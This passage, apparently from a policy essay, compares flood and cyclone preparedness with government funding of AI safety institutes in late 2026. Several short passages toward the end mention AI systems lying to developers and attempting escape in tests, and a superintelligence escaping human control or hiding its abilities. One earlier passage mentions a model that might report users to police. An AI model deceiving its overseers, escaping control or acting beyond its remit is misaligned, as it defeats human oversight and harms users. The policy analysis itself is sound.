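The mathematician David van Dantzig helped the commission decide how high the dikes should be. He looked for the height at which raising a dike any further would cost more than the flood damage it prevented. American benefit-cost ratios usually leave out this marginal test. Van Dantzig's analysis led to a standard requiring dikes on the most populated part of the coast to withstand a storm tide with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Engineers can use such a standard to show that a dike is inadequate before it fails, and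 later laws have required regular inspections against it.

The dedicated Delta Fund now pays for much of the work. It receives more than €1 billion a year from the national budget for flood protection and fresh water, or more than €55 per resident. BRIC offered an average of less than $4 per American a year between 2020 and 2023, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because more than half of the Netherlands is prone to flooding. The Delta Fund's unspent money carries over to the next year, so a delayed project doesn't lose its budget. Parliament can still reduce the fund's income.

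The fund started only in 2013, after the Dutch had already been investing for sixty years. A more likely explanation for those decades of investment is the country's water boards, local governments that look after dikes and drainage and do almost nothing else. Some date from the Middle Ages. The boards hold their own elections and collect their own taxes, so their spending on dikes doesn't have to compete with spending on hospitals. Today they pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes, and the national government pays the other half.

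The residents who pay a water board's taxes are also the ones who would be flooded. This avoids much of the problem in the county example, where federal taxpayers would cover most of the repairs. The Dutch also couldn't expect anyone else to pay for a flood that covered half the country.

Even in the Netherlands, residents who wanted to save old houses and river landscapes held up work on the river dikes in the 1970s and 1980s. Then the rivers rose dangerously in 1993 and again in 1995, when about 250,000 people had to leave their homes. The dikes held, but the danger prompted the government to pass an emergency law and finish the most urgent work within a few years. The Delta Fund, however, came out of a commission that the government appointed in 2007 without a recent flood in the Netherlands. Its members were worried about rising seas and had seen what Hurricane Katrina did to New Orleans.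 A government can therefore act in response to a disaster in another country, at least if it already has the institutions to do so.

### Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh

Bangladesh started to prepare for cyclones even though it was one of the poorest countries in the world. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. The Pakistani government's slow response added to public anger, the opposition won the election a month later, and by the end of 1971 Bangladesh was independent. Its leaders had good reason to believe that a cyclone could bring down a government, and Bussell thinks this kind of fear makes elites prepare.

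In 1972 the government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, in which volunteers spread warnings and help people to reach safety. It now has more than 76,000 volunteers. But warnings are of limited use to people with nowhere to go. When another great cyclone struck in 1991, there were far too few shelters, and about 140,000 people died. The government and foreign donors then built many more, and deaths fell sharply:

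| Cyclone | Approximate deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 or more |
| Gorky, 1991 | 140,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 |
| Amphan, 2020 | A few dozen |

Shelters and warnings account for only part of the decline. The storms differed in strength, and Sidr came ashore partly over mangrove forest, which weakened its surge. Roads, phones and forecasts also improved. Still, the authorities moved more than two million people to safety before Amphan, and they probably could not have done so without the shelters and volunteers. The program also shows how long a partial response can last. The 1970 disaster led to a warning system, but enough shelters were built only after a second disaster 21 years later.

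Much of Bangladesh's money for preparedness came from abroad. The World Bank approved $375 million in 2014 to build and repair shelters. A government that pays a small part of a program's cost has less reason to cut it, so Bangladesh is weaker evidence than the Netherlands that a country will keep funding preparedness from its own taxes.

The design of the shelters probably helped too. Most are primary schools for the rest of the year, so parents notice if the roof leaks, and a politician who opens one can take credit for a school even if no cyclone comes before the election. The volunteers cost little because the program mainly has to train and equip them. Both features help get around the problem that voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen.

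The two countries have little in common apart from a huge death toll and a recurring danger. It would be useful to know how many other countries had both and still let their defenses decay. Two successes can suggest what sustains funding, but they can't show that the same arrangements would work elsewhere. BRIC's statutory funding formula, for example, didn't prevent the administration from shutting the program down, although it gave the states grounds to sue.

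### Why some disasters change policy

Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, has studied why disasters that get similar attention affect policy so differently. Birkland calls these disasters focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at the same time as the government, so officials can't keep the problem off the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

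Earthquakes and hurricanes are the most useful pair to compare because both destroy buildings and kill people. An organized group of scientists and engineers working on earthquakes knew what they wanted from Congress. In 1977, six years after a deadly earthquake near Los Angeles, they got a national program for earthquake research and safer building. There was no comparable group for hurricanes at the time. Hearings after hurricanes dealt mostly with relief because the people who testified were victims and local officials who needed it.

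This fits both what the FEMA officials in Oakland remembered about Hurricane Andrew and the Dutch case, where engineers had been working on plans to close the estuaries before the 1953 flood. For perhaps a year or two after a disaster, a government will spend money it would otherwise refuse to spend. Nobody can design a flood barrier and build a coalition for it in that time, so people who have done that work beforehand have a large advantage.

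Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The disaster broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The law required safer tankers and made use of a fund financed by a tax on oil. The tax gives the fund a dependable income from the industry that causes the risk.

An accident can also harden a dispute. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, supporters of nuclear power argued that the safety systems had worked, while opponents took the accident as proof that they couldn't. COVID-19 seems to have had a similar effect in the United States, where vaccines and closures divided the parties. The country never set up a national commission on the pandemic like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

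In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland is cautious about how much governments learn. A disaster may lead to discussion without new ideas, or to a new law that changes little, and officials can forget what they do learn before the next event. New Orleans is a partial exception. After Katrina, Congress paid for a new system of levees, gates and pumps that cost about $14.5 billion, and the system held when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021. But local authorities have to maintain it with local taxes, and the ground beneath the levees is sinking, so the system will protect the city less each year unless they keep raising the levees.

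Birkland's theory explains laws and hearings better than budgets. Pandemic experts were at least as well organized as earthquake engineers, and in 2021 they had a detailed plan, a sympathetic president and a disaster that had affected every voter, but they didn't get the $65 billion. An organized group with a plan may be necessary for a disaster to lead to preparedness, but the pandemic suggests that it isn't enough when a divided legislature has to approve the money every year.

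## Whether AI safety capacity would be starved until a crisis

A government's AI safety capacity is the staff, testing facilities, legal powers and emergency plans it would use to detect, prevent and respond to serious harm from AI. Most of it is staff funded by yearly budgets, so it is more like disease surveillance, which governments have repeatedly let lapse between outbreaks, than like a dike. By late 2026 Britain was paying for a substantial testing institute and the United States for a very small one, though neither had suffered an AI disaster.

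### Budgets, staff and powers in late 2026

The American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and assists industry with voluntary standards. It can't make a company hand over a model. Unusually for a safety body, it is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

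The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million, and IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. The center has also struggled to keep a director. The government fired one within days of hiring them in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center.

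Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AI companies let it test models before release, but because it is a research organization, it depends on their cooperation.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It started with about $54 million and employs more than 100 experts, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. Those powers were due to start in August 2026.

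| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10–15 million a year | £66 million (about $88 million) a year | About $54 million to begin operations |
| Staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff | More than 100 experts |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it by law |
| Largest fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

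According to Egan and colleagues, the American government learns about new models mainly from companies that choose to share information, and in 2025 they shared unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the American and British institutes early access, while Google and xAI didn't mention sharing information with the government in the documents they published with their latest models. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the developer to lawsuits or regulation.

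They also want contingency plans for particular AI emergencies, regular joint exercises for officials and companies, and a way to review incidents. They think the center should get $59.2 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

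### The argument for expecting neglect

The case that governments will starve this capacity until a crisis applies the logic of the flood wall to AI:

1. When AI safety capacity works, nobody sees the harm it prevented.
2. Much of the benefit arrives after the next election.
3. Officials therefore get little credit for paying for it.
4. So governments leave it unfunded until a disaster forces them to act.

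Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion may not follow, because politicians sometimes pay for things that win them no votes.

### Harm that nobody sees

Testing produces findings without a disaster, so its results are easier to see than a flood wall's protection. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how the American and British institutes had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards against users tricking a model into giving forbidden help. But it is unclear from these accounts whether the testing prevented any harm, because the companies might have found the weaknesses themselves, or nobody might have exploited them.

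The United States has made this work less public. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter from the North Carolina Republican about reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings. An executive order that month also set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center's reports had stopped. The stop doesn't seem to have been immediate or complete, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first press reports of the instruction to stop publishing.

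It is reasonable to keep some findings secret, because describing a weakness can help an attacker. Budd accepted this and asked only that the center publish what it could. Still, voters can't reward work they aren't allowed to hear about, and the administration could reverse the choice to keep it secret.

Budd's letter also suggests how a testing center can win support without a disaster. It praises the center for showing businesses that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had security flaws. A firm choosing between AI products can use this finding right away, much as Bangladeshi parents use a cyclone shelter as a school.

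### Whether the benefits come too late

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, or about a 4% chance within a mayor's four-year term. No comparable figure exists for a serious AI incident. If its yearly chance were also 1%, officials would have the same reason to ignore it. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance within a term would be about 34%, and at 20% it would be 59%. In Benoît and Dubra's model, officials hide a risk that will probably not materialize before voters judge them. An official would therefore have reason to prepare openly only if the yearly chance exceeded about 16%, which would make an incident within the term more likely than not.

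The premise that the benefits of preparation arrive after leaders leave office is weaker for AI than for floods, because AI develops so quickly. Egan and colleagues report that between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's models went from completing software tasks that take a person about five minutes to completing ones that take more than two hours. A president can therefore face dangers in the last year of a term that hardly existed in the first. Testing also brings benefits sooner than construction does, because a developer can fix a weakness before releasing the model.

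But rapid change also makes the capacity wear out faster. Tests written for the AI models of 2023 are nearly useless for those of 2026, whereas a flood wall built in 2023 still works even if politicians forget about it. A government has to keep paying specialists to write new tests, and AI companies can offer those specialists far more money. Other defenses take longer than a term of office to build. Egan and colleagues point out that much of the response to AI-enabled threats lies outside AI, in areas such as detecting disease and protecting power and water systems.

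### Votes in the 2026 midterms

Polls from the November 2026 elections seem to conflict on whether American voters care about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as their most important issue when they could give any answer. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

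Much of the gap comes from how pollsters ask the questions. A voter who cares most about prices can still call AI a major factor when a pollster brings it up, and doesn't have to sacrifice anything to say so. Similarly, most Americans say they favor disaster preparedness, but few seem to vote on it.

The AI issues that moved voters were mostly visible ones that affected their own lives. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. By Gage's count, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found that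 Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races.

These results suggest that people will punish politicians for AI's immediate harms, but they don't show that a politician would gain votes by funding a testing center. A resident who votes to block a data center expects to avoid noise and higher electricity bills within a few years. The same resident probably wouldn't notice whether the government had tested the models running inside it.

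Campaign spending is even weaker evidence, because Democrats did so well everywhere. Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, about seven times the American center's yearly budget. Groups that favor lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry side, lost all three competitive races it picked. Two committees campaigned against allies of the industry, and all of their targets lost.

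Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes the effect of this money hard to isolate, and party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI. Nine of the two committees' ten targets were Republicans. A network funded by Anthropic backed candidates of both parties who favored AI safety, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry network, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by the safety network.

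Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic wave. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

The election results may still change policy if legislators believe that AI mattered. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's political committees less. He predicts that Congress will pass a law requiring testing of the most powerful models early in 2027, although the president would have to sign it. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to ask about the center's capacity and independence. If legislators act because they misread the election, they would be overestimating how much voters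 care about AI, whereas they usually seem to underestimate how much voters care about preparedness.

### What governments did before and after the incidents of 2026

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, before any AI disaster, which is the best evidence that governments don't always wait for a crisis. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and in the spring of 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a public letter asking companies to pause training larger models. This attention was enough to get both institutes started, but the two governments gave them quite different budgets.

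In 2026, security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models put pressure on governments to do more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In late October the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which would raise the institute's budget by almost half if spread over four years. The rest of the security package is £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defense, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

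The American response was much weaker. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards.

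The incidents therefore can't explain the difference between the two countries. Britain already had a large institute that could use more money, and a British government with a majority can expect Parliament to pass its budget. A funding increase in the United States needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. This fits research on focusing events, which found that the people who already had a plan were best placed to benefit from the attention earthquakes brought.

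The American record doesn't fit the argument perfectly either. Months before the September pact, the administration proposed in its 2027 budget request to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, although the request would cut NIST as a whole by more than a quarter, not counting projects that members of Congress had added. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

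The center has supporters in both the White House and Congress. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers in January that it would benefit from more resources, and OpenAI has also asked for more support for it. Yet in November its budget was still $10 million a year. This seems to be due more to the slow, divided budget process that held back pandemic money than to the government seeing no need to prepare.

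The American budget may also be low because the United States benefits from British testing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models in both countries, so when British testers find a flaw and the company fixes it, Americans are safer too. Depoorter argues that each government ignores how its preparations benefit others. If so, there would be too little testing everywhere, and the least in countries that can rely on another country's tests. This doesn't explain why Britain pays for testing, unless its government also hopes to gain influence or attract AI companies.

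The evidence suggests that governments may start to build AI safety capacity before a disaster, but that without one they can leave it far too small for years. This conclusion is more modest than the original argument.

### No loss records and no benefit-cost ratio

It is much harder to show that spending on preparedness is too small for AI than for floods. An engineer can look up how often a river has flooded and what the floods destroyed. No country has records of catastrophic losses caused by AI, so analysts cannot plot damage against probability as they do for a flood project, let alone compare what happened in places with and without an AI testing center.

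Analysts can still calculate how much the spending would have to reduce risk to break even. If a serious AI incident would cost $100 billion, the $59.2 million a year that Egan and colleagues recommend would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an incident by 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. If the incident would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of about 1 in 17,000 would be enough.

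No one can show that the center would pass this test, even though it sounds easy. Someone could defend any small agency this way by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation resembles the Chamber of Commerce's ratios, which also look high because the Chamber assumes that the disaster will happen. Nor does the calculation help in choosing between budgets of $28 million and $100 million, because that choice depends on what the additional staff would find.

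The claim that governments underinvest in AI safety capacity is therefore unproven in the strict sense, though a larger budget might still be reasonable as insurance. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, about $32,000 for every dollar of the center's yearly budget. This difference makes it doubtful that the center can keep up with the AI it is supposed to test, although it doesn't show what the right budget is.

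### Companies that pay for safety and resist rules

AI companies do some of the safety work themselves, which has no close parallel in flood policy. They test their own models and lose customers if a product fails badly. OpenAI also gave £5.6 million to the British institute's research program on keeping AI under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million worth of free use of their models.

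Private spending on AI safety reduces what the public has to pay, but it doesn't replace independent tests. A company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has reason to spend less on prevention than would be best for everyone. A company that looks hard for problems and discloses them can also appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, just as an official who prepares for a disaster can appear to have misjudged the risk. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model might contact police or journalists about a user's misconduct, although competitors' models later showed similar behavior in tests.

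The industry is also divided over regulation. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the network that opposes stricter rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that supports them. Either gift would fund the American center for more than two years. Donations this large could block a safety law or help pass one even if most voters' views stayed the same.

A testing institute that relies on companies for access has to stay on good terms with them. Some critics fear the White House might soften the American center's findings to please the industry. Others hope that working closely with the president's staff will bring the center more attention and money.

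### Disasters that leave no second chance

If a government neglects a flood wall and the wall fails, people die, but the country survives. The government can still rescue people, pay for repairs and build a better wall, as the Netherlands did after the 1953 flood.

Governments could still respond to many AI harms after they occur. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, the government could restore electricity, compensate victims and change the law. But some researchers fear that an AI system much more capable than people could escape human control permanently. If that happened, there might be no government left to provide relief and no later election for voters to punish anyone for failing to prepare.

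A catastrophe that can happen only once would make the political problem worse. When governments neglect flood protection, the floods that eventually follow can persuade them to invest in it. A one-time catastrophe would leave no such chance to learn, and a politician who ignored the danger would never face a worse penalty than one who took it seriously. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, and experts disagree deeply about that.

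### Must a disaster come first?

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, published an essay arguing that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Countries want economic growth from AI, and the United States and China don't trust each other to limit its military use. A crisis could break this deadlock. The essay's examples are the Chernobyl accident, which led to international nuclear safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks.

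Examples chosen in this way can't show how often a crisis has such an effect. COVID-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl, but afterwards Congress never funded the White House's $65 billion preparedness plan. Even according to the essay, past crises have not reliably produced good governance. The essay's argument is also about binding international agreements, which are harder to reach than a national budget, so Britain's early spending doesn't refute it.

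A more hopeful view is that political will can grow without a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to act on it. Britain's institute is the best evidence for this. If the United States passed a strong law in early 2027, as Hashim forecasts, that would also support this view, though not very clearly, because some people would count the incidents of 2026 as warning shots. If those incidents were warning shots, they had quite different effects in London and Washington.

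Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore involve a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

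They add that people get used to warnings. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and people may be used to such reports by the time a more competent attempt occurs. Even a large shock can fail to change policy. After COVID-19, governments did not stop the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic.

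Yudkowsky and Soares called the reaction to the signs so far a "collective shrug". That was a fair description of most governments in August 2025, but it fits less well now that Britain has increased its spending and American candidates have campaigned on AI. Neither change is the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want, though, and most voters' worries were about jobs and electricity bills, so their argument that a disaster would be misread remains plausible. The claim that a dangerous system would give no warning is more speculative, because it depends on the system being both highly capable and careful to hide its abilities.

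*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against centering policy on superintelligence. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit harm whatever its source. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they argue that email filters are a better place to stop phishing. They also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if one of those companies failed.

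Britain's October package partly follows this approach. About 70% of its £415 million for security goes to biological and cyber defenses, which would be useful even if advanced AI proved less dangerous than many people fear. That is a strong argument for funding resilience when a government is unsure whom to believe. But resilience spending faces the same political problems as other preparedness, as the shrinking budgets for disease surveillance show. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, resilience would also be insufficient, because filters and vaccines are poor protection against a system that can outthink the people using them.

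These writers disagree about whether to expect a useful crisis, but the Chatham House essay and Yudkowsky and Soares both say that the response to one will depend on what people prepared beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Iraq war, which some American officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks gave them an opening. Egan and colleagues add a reason to prepare that should appeal to the industry. They fear that a disaster would cause a public backlash and hold back American AI for years, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power.

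### Remedies from disaster policy

AI safety capacity probably needs a protected multi-year fund, like the Dutch Delta Fund, more than any other remedy, because so much of its cost is salaries. Specialists are unlikely to leave a well-paid job for a center that may lose its budget or its director within months. The British institute says it has "long-term resourcing commitments", which may help it recruit. Obernolte's bill would give the American center a firmer legal basis, but Congress can authorize money without providing it, and FEMA cancelled BRIC even though a law described how to fund it.

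Congress could make the center less dependent on yearly budgets by charging AI companies, as it taxed oil to pay for spills. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. A 0.1% levy on that revenue alone would have raised $16 million, more than the center's allocation for the whole year. The money should go to the center under a fixed formula, because companies that could choose how much to give would have influence over the people who test their products.

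Publishing test results would help make prevention visible. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles into walls and publish the data. An AI center could release a summary of each test once the developer had fixed any problems, though it would have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

Regular publication would also begin to build the loss record that AI policy lacks, if the center reported incidents and near misses, how it found them, and what losses they caused. The record could show which smaller failures are becoming more common and whether testing catches them, though it couldn't give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

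Rehearsed emergency plans are the cheapest of these measures. Egan and colleagues recommend that AI companies help the federal cybersecurity agency update its incident plans, and that officials practice them with companies and outside experts. For example, an afternoon exercise about an AI agent spreading through hospital computers could reveal that nobody present knows who can order the developer to shut it down, or under what law.

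They also want the White House to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements fail. A draft costs little and commits nobody, so it should be easier to get through a divided government than a new regulator would be. It would become useful in the year or two after an incident, when politicians are willing to act and would otherwise have to write a law in a hurry.
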